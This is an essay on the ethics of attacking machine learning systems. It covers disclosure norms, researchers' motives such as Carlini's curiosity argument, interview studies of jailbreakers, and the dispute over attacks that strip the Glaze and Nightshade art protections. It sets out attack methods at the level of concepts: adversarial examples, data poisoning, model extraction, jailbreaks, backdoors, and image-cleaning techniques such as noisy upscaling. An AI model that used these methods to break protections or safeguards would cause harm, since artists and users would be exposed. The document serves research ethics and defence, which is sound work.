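# The ethics of attacking machine learning systems for research: motives, disclosure and scope

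## What attacks on machine learning are, and how security research came to handle flaws

To build a machine learning system, a programmer sets up a training procedure that adjusts a model until it fits a large collection of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that the model ends up following. Such systems can fail in odd ways, and researchers have been making them fail on purpose for about two decades. They fool image classifiers, corrupt training data, copy models and recover private records that a model was trained on. In this literature, an attack is any deliberate attempt to make a machine learning system fail, leak information or misbehave, and the attacker is usually a researcher who intends to publish.

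A published attack on a machine learning system reaches the engineers who could repair the system and the criminals who would exploit it at the same time. Researchers disagree about whether their motives matter ethically, when and to whom they should report flaws, which systems they may attack without permission, and whether the work must aim to make models safer. Much of the vocabulary for these disputes comes from computer security, where people had already argued for decades about how to handle newly discovered flaws.

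### The main kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Four kinds of attack matter most for the ethical debate.

The best known attack on machine learning is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. A few stickers on a stop sign can lead a car's vision system to read it as a speed limit sign. In the usual formal version, the attacker starts with an input x that the model gets right and searches for an input x′ that it gets wrong, while keeping the size of the difference, ‖x′ − x‖, below a small bound ε. If ε is small enough, a person can't see the difference.

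Poisoning happens earlier, during training. Suppose a mail provider trains its spam filter on user reports. A spammer with many accounts can train the filter to let their spam through by marking it as wanted mail.

Extraction means recovering a model's training data, or part of the model itself, by querying it. A language model whose training text included private letters may reproduce a phone number from one of them. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) report in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that in special cases attackers have rebuilt a model from its answers alone, down to the last digit a computer stores. The researchers worked with the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws.

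A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot that normally refuses to explain how to break into a house might do so after a user rewords the request. Developers also commission attacks of all these kinds on their own products. They call this red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as its adversary.

A paper that presents an attack normally states a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Spring and colleagues noticed that security teams and machine learning researchers use the term differently. Security teams build a threat model by observing real adversaries, while machine learning researchers mostly declare one, favouring assumptions that make the mathematics tractable. One such assumption is the bound ε, which limits how much the attacker can change an input. An attacker who can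 change a file at all can usually change all of it, so there is little reason to expect only tiny changes. These assumptions matter ethically because the harm a published attack can do depends partly on whether anyone can carry it out.

### Silence, coordinated disclosure and full disclosure

*What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, by CERT/CC, describes the options for someone who finds a flaw. The finder can keep silent, sometimes because a non-disclosure agreement requires it. In full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, including demonstration code, and gives the vendor (the company that makes the product) less than a day's warning or none. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately, proposes a publication date, and publishes when a patch is ready or the time runs out. The waiting period is the time between telling the vendor and telling the public.

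In the early years of computing, people who found a security flaw usually told the vendor quietly, according to the security expert Schneier (2001) in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*. From 1988 they could tell CERT, which checked the report, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix existed. Since nothing appeared before the fix, vendors had no reason to hurry, and many flaws stayed open for years. Some vendors threatened the people who reported flaws. Frustrated researchers began to post full details on public mailing lists, and vendors began to patch once the press covered the flaws. Schneier gives an economic explanation in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, arguing that a flaw hurts customers much more than the vendor until publicity makes it hurt the vendor too.

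Full disclosure also helped attackers. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* quotes Marcus Ranum, the founder of an intrusion-detection software company, complaining that full disclosure was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", unskilled people who run attack tools that others wrote. In October 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy" and pointed to Code Red, Nimda and other malicious programs that had appeared after researchers showed how the underlying flaws worked.

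Schneier pictured the disagreement as a graph of danger against time. Danger rises when somebody discovers a flaw, rises again as word spreads, and jumps when somebody writes a tool that anyone can run. It falls when the vendor issues a patch, but never to zero, because many people do not install patches. Both camps want the area under this curve to be small. Advocates of secrecy try to keep the curve low by limiting who knows, and advocates of disclosure try to shorten it by forcing a quick repair. Schneier concluded that disclosure had helped much more than it hurt, but he was a partisan judging from what he had seen, and nobody had measured the area. He still wanted vendors to get a few weeks' notice, and opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody can easily fix, such as air traffic control.

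By then the camps were converging. CERT was giving vendors 45 days, and Microsoft was proposing 30. Coordinated disclosure gave vendors a head start and researchers a date on which they could publish. Schneier says it works because the threat of publication is almost as good as publication. If he is right, it stops working when researchers are no longer free to publish.

Vendors liked to call the compromise "responsible disclosure", a loaded name because it implies that anyone who publishes sooner is irresponsible. In draft guidelines, Christey and Wysopal had tried to define "responsible" neutrally, to mean only that the parties recognised a "formal, repeatable process". That definition did not catch on, and in 2010 Wysopal was calling the word "too loaded". Microsoft quoted him in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) when it replaced "responsible" with "coordinated". Dino Dai Zovi,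 a researcher quoted in Computerworld's *Drop responsible from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges*, welcomed the change because the old term had implied that "anything other than Microsoft's strict definition is irresponsible". The new policy was mostly the old one renamed, though Microsoft now accepted that details might come out before a patch if attacks had already begun.

Coordinated disclosure depends on keeping a flaw secret for some weeks, and in ordinary software AI tools are making that harder. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, described open-source projects under a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people who search code with language models. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any such flaw and to give up on embargoes. Coopersmith (2026), quoting this in a reply on the same mailing list, added that other maintainers seemed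 to agree. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* recounts one embargo that failed this way. A researcher had agreed with Linux distributors on five days of secrecy, but within hours other people had independently found and published the same class of flaw, before any distributor had a patch ready.

### How a flaw in a model differs from a software bug

These customs developed around bugs, which are coding mistakes that a programmer can usually find and fix. In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) examined how well the customs would fit learned models and found four differences. Patches are harder to make and often only partial. Many systems stay vulnerable because the vendor cannot or will not fix them. A flaw may exist only in one user's copy, if the model has adapted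 to that user's face or voice. Demonstration attacks tend to be brittle, so they are less useful to a real attacker than the equivalent code for ordinary software.

Flaws in machine learning systems can be difficult to patch. The winning entry in a competition to harden image classifiers against adversarial examples cut accuracy from 79 to 62 percent and required additional training on over a billion images. The same kind of alteration still fooled the classifier more than half the time. A defence against one attack can also make another easier: a classifier that resists attempts to hide a tank may become more likely to detect tanks where there are none. Even a known fix may be too expensive. OpenAI noticed a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 but decided that it was not critical enough to justify retraining, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million.

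Two years earlier, Spring and colleagues had used a thought experiment to ask what would happen if flaws in machine learning got numbers in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of software flaws. The list held about 140,000 entries by August 2020, and security teams mostly fix the flaws that have numbers.

The first case Spring and colleagues considered was gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, which leaves classifiers open to adversarial examples. Nobody owns gradient descent, so there is no vendor to notify, and because nobody knew how to use it securely, a CVE entry for it would have stayed open indefinitely. The usual severity score is based on a reasonable worst case. Here it was the maximum of 10.0, because the same procedure might have trained the software that steers a car. Under a literal reading of the CVE rules, the flaw qualified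 for a CVE number. Several CERT/CC analysts felt that it was a general category of weakness instead, and Spring and colleagues left the question open.

The second, narrower case was a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid the wearer from two popular person-detection models. Advice can be concrete when the model and the trick are specific. For example, a site could enforce a dress code or switch to infrared cameras, which are much harder to fool with clothing. But every trained model of the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every release would have carried open vulnerability entries from its first day. Spring and colleagues also foresaw a clash over disclosure. Security researchers normally warned the vendor, whereas machine learning researchers posted their attacks without warning anyone, a norm the paper calls "zero notification".

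Both works describe the models of their day, and parts are now out of date. Lohn and Hoffman thought demonstration attacks were mostly useful as warnings, but in 2025 Vassilev and colleagues wrote that attackers' methods had worked under real-world conditions and that their impact was steadily increasing. Besides flaws peculiar to one user's copy of a model, there is now concern about flaws that carry over to many companies' models, which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call universal in *FLARE-AI*. Companies that receive a report do not pass it on by default, so the finder has to write to each affected company. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems let the reporter stay anonymous.

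Whether something is a flaw can be a matter of judgement. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the report of an expert workshop, gives the example of sunglasses, which make a face harder for a recognition system to identify. It is hard to say whether someone wearing them is attacking the system or just wearing them for the sun. The answer also depends on how machine learning is used, since stickers on stop signs were no threat to it before there were self-driving cars.

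The range of problems that count as flaws has also widened. In 2020 Spring and colleagues excluded fairness as separate from security. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition covers biased and deceptive models as well as insecure ones, so a security vulnerability is one kind of flaw among several. Because implicit policies are unwritten, a finder and a developer can look at the same output and disagree in good faith about whether there is anything to report.

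### The four principles of the Menlo Report

Computer security had borrowed ethical guidance from medicine. The Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles for research on human subjects. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012), in *The Menlo Report*, adapted these principles to research on computers and networks and added a fourth. Because an experiment on a computer system can hurt people who never took part in it, they also considered whether research could harm humans, not only whether it had human subjects.

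Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, normally by getting their informed consent. A researcher planning an attack would have to ask whose data or service it would affect and whether those people have agreed. Getting consent is often impractical, for example when the people affected are the owners of hundreds of thousands of hijacked home computers. An ethics board may then waive the requirement if the risk is minimal.

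Beneficence is the duty to keep probable harm low and probable benefit high. For research on attacks, this means considering who could use the published result to hurt someone, and whether the likely benefit to society outweighs that risk. Benefits to the researcher's career do not count. The principle allows some risk, because requiring none would rule out much useful work.

Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues treat the disclosure of flaws as a matter of justice. They observe that who is harmed and who benefits when an attack becomes public changes over time, because malicious actors may exploit a flaw faster than anyone can repair it.

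The added principle is respect for law and public interest. It requires researchers to check which laws, contracts and terms of use apply, and to be open about methods and results. The question is whether the researcher could publicly defend the attack given those rules. Where laws conflict with one another or with the public interest, a researcher may still be able to justify going ahead, but must be ready to accept the consequences.

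*The Menlo Report* had no means of enforcement, and it noted that computer researchers often bypassed ethics boards because they believed they were not doing research on people. In machine learning, that belief was reasonable for a long time. Around 2018, most of the models that researchers attacked were classifiers trained on public image collections. They had no users, and a successful attack produced a wrong label in a results table. As late as 2023, Musser and colleagues reported that attacks had mostly taken place in research settings. But general-purpose AI now has billions of users, according to Longpre and colleagues, who add that many people who find a jailbreak simply post it on social media.

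## The case that curiosity is a good enough motive

Many people who post jailbreaks do it for fun, and so do some of the most accomplished researchers in the field, including Nicholas Carlini, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. In *Why I attack* (2024), he defended enjoyment as a reason for breaking machine learning systems, after a professor whose defences he had broken questioned whether he cared about improving security at all.

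### The argument of *Why I attack*

Carlini opens with a concession. He attacks systems because he finds it enjoyable and exciting, and not out of some "fundamental desire" to do good. People who do have that desire become public defenders or look after the elderly, he writes, and they "are better people than you or me". What he denies is that someone who enjoys breaking things must be indifferent to the people affected. His argument comes to roughly this:

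1. Carlini attacks systems because he likes puzzles, and a defence is a puzzle.
2. People get far more done on important problems that interest them than on problems they have to force themselves to work on.
3. Nobody can fix a system without knowing that it is broken, so somebody has to do the breaking.
4. Few other people want to.
5. Researchers show whether they care about harm by how they handle what they find, whatever made them start looking.

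If all this is right, someone who attacks for fun can be doing valuable work and doing it responsibly.

Carlini made the point about productivity at more length in an interview for Latent Space's *Why you should write your own LLM benchmarks* (2024), when the hosts passed on a question from DeepMind's head of security about why he did not build defences. He said he had tried and found it no fun. His doctoral thesis had to include a defence, which became a chapter but never a paper. He could retrain as a doctor, but he expects he would work nine to five and do the job worse than someone who wanted to be there. His rule is to multiply how valuable a problem is by how much you can do about it, and choose the problem with the largest product. For example, someone who could solve half of a problem worth 40 would do more good working on that (20) than solving a tenth of a problem worth 100 (10).

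Interest affects this calculation only through p. It probably raises p, but Carlini's evidence is his own career, and people who followed their interests without success are rarely interviewed on podcasts.

The claim that somebody has to do the breaking rests on Carlini's point that no standard test can show that a defence works, because the attack that matters is the one designed for that particular defence. A new defence stays unproven until a skilled person has spent time trying to defeat it. It helps if that person enjoys the work, which is hard because it requires understanding the system better than its builder, who presumably knows of no flaws in it.

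It is less clear how few other people do this work. Carlini writes that he has coauthored more attacks on defences against adversarial examples than everyone else put together. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind* (2025), he limited this claim to the number of defences broken, and only to defences for image classifiers. He said the reason was that he enjoys the work and does it "before other people get to it", which suggests that others would have done some of it. Another researcher independently found his method for stealing part of a language model and published it a week after he did.

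In ordinary software, people who look for flaws are no longer scarce. In a comment that the developer Simon Willison collected in 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, said he was spending hours a day on a "tsunami" of security reports, many of them really good. Breaking a new defence for a model is a different job from finding a bug in curl, so these reports do not refute Carlini. But if someone else would have published the same attack a month later, the curious researcher has contributed a month's warning, which makes the work less valuable but not wrong.

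As evidence that he cares about harm, Carlini points to his record of reporting some flaws privately and publishing others at once, depending on whether waiting would protect anyone. Disclosure is sensible evidence, since outsiders can check when a researcher told a company about a flaw but not how much the researcher enjoyed finding it. But disclosure comes after the researcher has chosen a target, and Carlini says little about that choice except that the work should be important as well as interesting.

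### Motive, intention and conduct

A motive is what moves someone to act, an intention is what they mean to bring about, and conduct is what they do. Suppose a researcher tries to extract patient records from a hospital's model. Their motive might be a love of puzzles, and their intention might be to show that the model leaks records. Their conduct includes asking the hospital's permission, deciding how many records to extract, deleting them afterwards and telling the hospital what they found.

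Carlini's argument depends on judging an action by its intention and conduct, not its motive. The philosopher John Stuart Mill held almost the same view in *Utilitarianism*. He argued that someone who saves another person from drowning does what is right, whether out of duty or in the hope of a reward. Mill thought the motive bears on "the worth of the agent" but not on whether the action was right. This fits Carlini's concession that people who act to do good are better people, since he claims only that his work is permissible and not that he is admirable for doing it.

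J. Llewellyn Davies, a clergyman, objected to Mill with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls the man out to torture him, and Davies argued that this rescue is not morally right. Mill answered that Davies had confused motive with intention, which is what the agent "wills to do". The tyrant intends to torture the man, and the rescue is the first step. In the same way, a researcher who extracts patient records to sell them is doing something different from one who extracts them to show that they leak, and a love of puzzles would not excuse the sale.

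Mill's line between motives and intentions is harder to defend than it looks. Ridge (2002), in *Mill's Intentions and Motives*, notes that one would expect a utilitarian to treat the two alike, since either might affect the consequences of what someone does. On the standard version of consequentialism that Sverdlik sets out in *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, the right act is the one with the best consequences, so neither would count in its own right. But Mill says that a motive makes no difference to the morality of an act *when* it makes no difference to the act itself. Whether curiosity matters morally in attack research therefore depends largely on whether curious people act differently.

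Two researchers, Ana and Tom, each test a hospital's model. Both get permission, extract the same twenty records, delete them, give the hospital 90 days to respond and publish the same paper. Ana did it to see whether she could, and Tom did it because he worries about patients. The patients are equally safe after either project, and Ana has wronged nobody. We may think better of Tom, but it is hard to see on what grounds an ethics board could approve his project and reject hers.

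The example favours Carlini by stipulating that the two researchers behave identically, but real projects involve many small decisions that nobody else sees. Twenty records may be enough to prove the point, but a researcher may still find the next one interesting. Someone may also have to spend a dull week finding out which other hospitals use the same model. Mill allowed that motives matter a great deal when they reveal a habitual disposition that is likely to lead to useful or harmful actions. A hospital deciding whom to let in could therefore reasonably ask about motives, to help it guess what each researcher will do when no rule applies.

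It would be only a guess, and it could go either way. Tom's worry about patients might tempt him to exaggerate the flaw so that the hospital takes it seriously, whereas Ana might care mostly about getting the answer right. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham headed a section of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* "No Motives Either Constantly Good Or Constantly Bad". Curiosity was one of his examples of how language hides this. His *A Table of the Springs of Action* lists neutral names for it, such as "love of experiment", next to flattering ones ("laudable curiosity") and insulting ones ("pryingness", "meddlesomeness"). Critics and admirers of attack research can agree on what motivated the researcher and still use different words for it.

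### What people who attack models say about their motives

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who attack language models, conducted in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The interviewers started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each for further names. Participants included machine learning researchers, an artist, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems) and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviewers then looked for recurring themes in nearly 27 hours of recordings. This method is good for identifying the kinds of motive people have, but it was not meant to estimate how common each is among attackers in general.

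Most of the participants in Inie and colleagues' study attacked models mainly because they enjoyed it, and did so in their own time. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Another would wonder whether a model would do a particular thing, then spend an hour or two in "a sort of a trance state of trial and error". Many (in this study, between seven and 13 people) also worried about harm. One of them wanted to show that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not have the technology under control. The researchers distinguish motives like these from goals, which they define as measurable things that people work towards. Someone who plays with a model for fun may still have the goal of exposing a leak so that developers do not build it into future systems.

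The participants reported no malice, but the study was unlikely to find any because the team recruited people who shared their attacks openly and included harmless intent in its definition of red teaming. The team also acknowledged that interviewees were unlikely to confess to illegal activity.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed a more academic group of 22 people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts for provoking bad behaviour from language models. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Twelve had built their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. The team had invited 76 people, starting with those whose work had the most downloads, stars and citations. Only three of the 16 invited from industry took part.

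Four kinds of motive came up in these interviews. Some participants had seen ordinary users get round a chatbot's safeguards, such as Reddit users who posted conversations with detailed answers about robbery. Others wanted to fill technical gaps. One of them disliked projects that only reworded prompts, because he felt they contributed little technically. A third group responded to what Alvarado Garcia and colleagues call organisational influences. One participant tested whether models met the requirements of the European Union's AI Act, and another had started with a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Several wanted to make models safer after finding the flaws. "We really care about fixing vulnerabilities after red teaming," one said.

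Fun is not on this list, perhaps because the interviewers asked people about datasets and papers they had already published, and people answered with the reasons they would give in a paper's introduction. The two teams also talked to different kinds of people about different work, so the contrast does not show that duty has replaced fun as a motive since ChatGPT appeared. Neither team set out to test whether curious people handle flaws worse than worried people do, which would be the most direct evidence on Carlini's argument.

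Careers and reputations are motives too. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed worked on professional red teams, and another, who did not, said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." When the interviewers asked about outside motives, many participants mentioned social credit. One had been pleased that a joke with ChatGPT reached 100,000 people. Carlini entered the field partly for practical reasons. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), he explained that he needed a dissertation topic in 2016 and wanted an area that seemed promising and had very little existing work.

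Attack research also offers prestige. Carlini's home page lists best paper awards. In *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019* (2024), he regretted not pursuing an early idea about corrupted training data, because he could have claimed the first poisoning attacks on deep learning models. He also noted that an idea for breaking detectors of adversarial examples had become his fifth most cited paper.

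The evidence for money as a motive is weaker. Companies pay bounties for reported flaws, but *Why I attack* mentions them only in passing, when Carlini recalls the website flaws he used to report: "Maybe I'd get a bug bounty." Money was sometimes on offer, but the remark is little evidence that he reported flaws to earn it.

Most people in this work probably have several motives at once. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he chose to move to Anthropic mainly because he could have "maximum impact" there, but also that he was looking forward to "a bunch of fun research projects". An ethics rule that demanded pure concern for others would exclude nearly everyone, and nobody could enforce it. The Menlo Report has a more workable rule, under which career benefits don't count as a justification for risk. Researchers can still want those benefits, as long as the project is worth the risk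 without them.

### Amusing targets and unnoticed harm

Curiosity can be a poor guide to what matters. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had made a game of getting a chatbot to suggest cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead. Instructions for raising the dead endanger nobody, and trying to get them takes time that could be spent finding out whether the same chatbot leaks passwords.

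Academic researchers can also enjoy the puzzles of attacking models for years without deciding what the work is for. Carlini told Latent Space that GPT-4 would have been essentially the same if the study of adversarial examples had never existed. Attacks on ordinary computers, by contrast, changed how engineers design processors and databases. He thought attacks on models had rarely been compelling enough for anyone to make a product less useful to stop them. His theft of part of OpenAI's models, with the company's permission, was one of the first exceptions, because OpenAI restricted its service afterwards. It also bothered him that the field had not turned to real systems once people began to use them. In his slides for *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022), he was still asking why anyone studied the subject, and offered three possible aims: general robustness, robustness to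 the worst possible attack, and robustness to practical attacks.

He answers the charge of irrelevance by arguing that early work gives researchers a head start. When nobody uses a technology yet, a security researcher can either wait or guess what future systems will look like and attack those. He accepts that some guesses will be wrong but thinks waiting is worse, because people will eventually use the technology. Language models are his best example. rob137 (2026), in *fun toys*, quotes him saying that for years he had considered them "fun toys" with no practical use. He studied them anyway, and they turned out to matter enormously. This is one lucky case, though, and nobody has counted the technologies that never became useful.

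Choosing projects for their importance might not have worked much better than following curiosity. Carlini's notes show that he pursued only about one in five of the ideas he had thought good enough to write down. Fairly often, he passed over an idea because he thought it wouldn't matter, and it later became important. One such idea was to train a model to get chosen inputs wrong while behaving normally on everything else. He considered writing that paper in the summer of 2017 but decided it probably wouldn't be interesting, so neither his curiosity nor his estimate of its importance led him to pursue it. Other researchers published the idea, now known as a backdoor, later that year.

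Harm to other people is a more serious worry than wasted time. In the rule that multiplies value by productivity, value can be negative, and then enthusiasm makes things worse. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris released a self-spreading program that, as Inie and colleagues recount, brought down the early internet. He had written it "simply to see if it could be done". He acted out of almost pure curiosity and didn't think enough about other people's computers.

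Their interviews also suggest that curious people can overlook less obvious harms. Only two participants are recorded as raising bias against groups of people when specific harms came up, although the interviewers had not asked about harms directly. One participant said, "I don't think we care if an AI says racist things." The same person worried that Altman's company might kill everyone. His concern about one kind of harm did not make him attentive to another, so replacing curious attackers with worried ones would not obviously solve the problem, and asking the people likely to be affected might do more.

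Carlini can reply that he never defended curiosity alone, since he also requires the work to be important. That is a fair reading of the essay, and it makes the argument more modest than the opening suggests. Enjoyment explains why he works so hard at attacks, but their importance and his care with the results are what justify them. A researcher who felt no enjoyment could give the same justification.

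Carlini has since put more weight on importance. In a talk published as *Are LLMs worth it* (2025), he told language model researchers to ask whether their work was good for the world, and said he did not want to be remembered like the people who improved cigarettes in the 1950s. By then he was spending about half his time on risks he would once have called science fiction. He still thought interest mattered, and that researchers can't be expected to do equally good work on an arbitrary problem. After an earlier talk, a cryptographer told him that cryptographers hadn't made the problem and that he just wanted to get on with his proofs. Carlini admitted that he had no great counterargument, but he thought the people who build language models had no such excuse. Researchers who attack the models fall somewhere between the two groups, and those who do so for an AI company, as Carlini does, are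 closer to the builders.

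## The case that attackers owe a duty to the people a tool protects

Ben Zhao, the professor who questioned Carlini's motives, co-leads the University of Chicago laboratory that makes Glaze. Artists run this free program on their pictures before posting them, to stop AI models from copying their style. In June 2024 Carlini and three colleagues published a study showing how to get round Glaze. Zhao criticised him on a public Discord server with 15,000 members, apparently for not giving "a shit about people", a phrase Carlini quotes in his reply. According to Carlini, Zhao had made much the same complaint the year before.

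Carlini took Zhao's complaint as a dispute about his motives, but it also makes sense as a claim about duty. Most attack research embarrasses a company or another academic. An attack on Glaze affects illustrators, who didn't agree to it and can't repair the tool themselves. If they depend on Glaze, a researcher who breaks it may owe them something, regardless of what the researcher owes its makers. Carlini does not deny this. He thinks researchers owe artists a prompt warning, while Zhao's lab thinks artists are better off with a flawed tool that somebody keeps improving.

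### What Glaze does and who uses it

Someone can copy an illustrator's style by downloading some of her pictures, training an existing image generator a little further on them, and then asking it for new pictures in her name. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) tells how this happened to Greg Rutkowski, who has painted for the games Magic: The Gathering and Dungeons & Dragons. When he searched for himself on Google, he found "Fake works, signed by my name." He described this at an online meeting of artists in 2022. Zhao attended because a Belgian illustrator had asked his lab for help. The host, the painter Karla Ortiz, said she would love a tool that made an image generator produce bananas when someone typed her name. The lab released Glaze four months after the meeting.

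Glaze turns each picture into an adversarial example, which an image generator processes as a picture in another style. A model might process a realistic charcoal portrait as an abstract painting by Jackson Pollock, for example. A model trained on a set of these portraits learns the wrong style and reproduces it in its imitations. In 2024 the lab added Nightshade, which poisons training data. If enough pictures of cats have gone through Nightshade, a model trained on them starts drawing chairs when someone asks for a cat. Both tools attack machine learning systems, so Carlini and his colleagues were attacking something that was itself an attack on those systems.

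By March 2025, people had downloaded Glaze more than five million times and Nightshade more than two million times, according to Chicago magazine. Downloads include updates and copies that nobody uses, so the number of artists who use the tools is probably much smaller. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), which Zhao co-wrote, surveyed about 200 artists. Of the 169 who had taken some action against AI, 71 percent used Glaze.

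On the Glaze website, the lab warns that the tool is not a permanent solution and that a future algorithm could expose previously protected art. It also warns that Glaze does little for styles that image generators have already learned well, such as Van Gogh's. The lab hopes to protect artists until legal protections are in place. Glaze is free, but the lab keeps the code closed to make attacks harder to design.

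### The study of three protection tools

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They protected 18 pictures by each of ten artists and tried four ways of getting round the protection. All four clean the pictures with generally available techniques. The most successful, noisy upscaling, adds random noise and then uses an image-enlarging model to repaint what the noise has covered.

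The team trained some image generators on the cleaned pictures and others on unprotected pictures by the same artists, then gave them all the same ten prompts. Paid annotators compared pairs of images, one from each kind of generator, and chose the better one. If the protection had failed completely, they would have chosen the image from the generator trained on cleaned pictures about half the time. With noisy upscaling, the median rate was above 40 percent for each of the three tools. Hönig and colleagues concluded that the tools gave artists a false sense of security.

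The team also approached artists, but most were understandably reluctant to help with a study of how to copy them. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because paid annotators can judge whether two pictures look alike but may miss things that matter to the artist or to a client deciding whether to hire her.

The evidence from Zhao's lab has the opposite weakness. *Glaze* (2023) reported a survey of 1,156 artists, of whom over 93 percent thought the tool protected styles effectively and over 88 percent wanted to use it. Artists know more about style than paid annotators do, but those who volunteer for a study of a tool made for them probably want it to work. Hönig and colleagues also gave the tools a harder test, because their mimics deliberately cleaned the pictures before training on them.

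### The Glaze team's reply

Zhao's lab replied on the Glaze website, thanking the researchers for testing the tool rigorously and for sharing the paper before publishing it. The lab's own tests confirmed that noisy upscaling significantly damaged the protection in Glaze 1.1 and did some damage in version 2.0. On the same day, the lab released version 2.1, with changes meant to resist the attack.

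The reply also pointed out that the more of Glaze the attack removes, the more of the original picture it replaces with the model's guesses. Cartoons and other pictures with flat colours survive this fairly well, so their artists are the most exposed. Faces and heavily textured paintings often lose a lot of detail, including some of the style the mimic was trying to copy.

The lab's main objection was that an imperfect tool is still worth having. Spammers get past email filters all the time, but that is no reason to do without filters. Artists are losing income to mimicry every day, so a tool that works for a year helps them for that year even if somebody then breaks it. The lab said that most artists understand that attackers and defenders will keep competing, and that they will update the program and glaze their pictures again. It thought Hönig and colleagues had underestimated how resilient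 artists are and how much they are prepared to do to protect their work.

This is a good reply, particularly because many mimics are hobbyists at home. A hobbyist who has to find, install and run another program before copying one illustrator might give up or copy someone else, so Glaze can help many artists even if it doesn't stop determined mimics.

The lab summed up the paper as claiming that imperfect protection is worse than none. The case against Glaze needs only the weaker claim that some artists trusted the tool and took risks they would otherwise have avoided.

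The comparison with spam filters also fails for pictures that people have already downloaded. When a filter improves, tomorrow's inbox is safer and yesterday's spam hardly matters, but every downloaded copy of a picture posted in 2023 keeps its 2023 protection. Carlini points out that a mimic can save a batch of glazed pictures, wait some months for an attack to appear, and then train on them. Glazing the pictures again protects them only from people who don't have them yet, which is still useful, especially for an artist's new work.

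### Attacks on Glaze and Nightshade since 2024

The lab's position depends on keeping up with attackers, which it did with some success early on. In 2023 other researchers published IMPRESS, a method for cleaning glazed pictures. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, ran the code and found that it had little effect except for well-known historical artists whose work was already in the model's original training data.

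The attacks since then have been harder to dismiss. *BridgePure* (2024) tested a method on version 2.1, which the lab had strengthened against noisy upscaling. The method assumes that the attacker has a few pictures both with and without protection. The test used five or ten such pairs by an artist who had given permission. A leak that small can be enough to break the protection. Keeping the code closed does little to prevent this, because anyone who can run a protection tool can make pairs from their own pictures.

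In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) presented a program that recognises protected pictures and removes the protection. It detected pictures treated with Nightshade with 99.98 percent accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the program also works well on Glaze. The changes these tools make are more regular than the pictures they are hidden in, so a model can learn to pick them out. A small update to Glaze would probably not fix this weakness.

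A year later, *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) suggested that attackers no longer needed a special program. One of its tests, on Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist, is less impressive than it sounds because image generators can already imitate Van Gogh. Still, several teams using different methods have now reached the same conclusion, so it is reasonable to believe that someone who wants to remove these protections usually can.

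The Glaze website now offers version 2.2, which it advertises as supporting newer graphics cards. Its page on the tool's limits lists two known attacks, IMPRESS and noisy upscaling, but not BridgePure or LightShed, so an artist who relied on it would underestimate the risks. In its reply to Hönig and colleagues, the lab had promised to do its best to be transparent with artists and help them understand those risks.

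### Would artists have acted differently?

Even if Glaze is weaker than artists believed, believing in it may not have harmed them. Suppose having her style copied would cost an illustrator $30,000, and the chance of this is 50 percent without protection. She thinks Glaze cuts the chance to 10 percent, but it only cuts it to 40. She therefore expects to lose $3,000 on average by posting her work, when the true figure is $12,000.

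Mara and Jo are two illustrators in this position. Mara expects posting to bring her $10,000 in commissions. She posts because she trusts Glaze, and would have kept her work offline if she had known how little it protects her. Jo expects $20,000. She would have posted without protection, at an average loss of $15,000, so Glaze saves her $3,000, though she thinks it saves her much more. The false sense of security harms Mara but not Jo. In general, it harms artists whose gain from posting lies between the loss they expect and their actual loss.

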